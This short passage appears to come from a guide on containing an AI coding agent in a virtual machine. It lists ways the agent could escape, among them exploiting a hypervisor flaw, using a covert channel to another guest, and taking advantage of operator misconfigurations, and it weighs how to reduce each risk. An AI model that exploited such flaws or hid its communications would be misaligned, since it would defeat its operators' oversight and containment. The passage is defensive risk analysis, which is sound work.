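- She may have made a mistake in the setup, such as a relay that forwards messages to other addresses.
- The agent may exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or use a covert channel to another guest.
- After a job stalls, she may give the next guest open internet access and forget to take it away.

She can reduce most of these risks with better checks, a smaller hypervisor or a more careful setup. The first two risks are harder to reduce by narrowing the scope further, because she asked the agent to write code that other people will run, and an agent that can do that can also write bad code.
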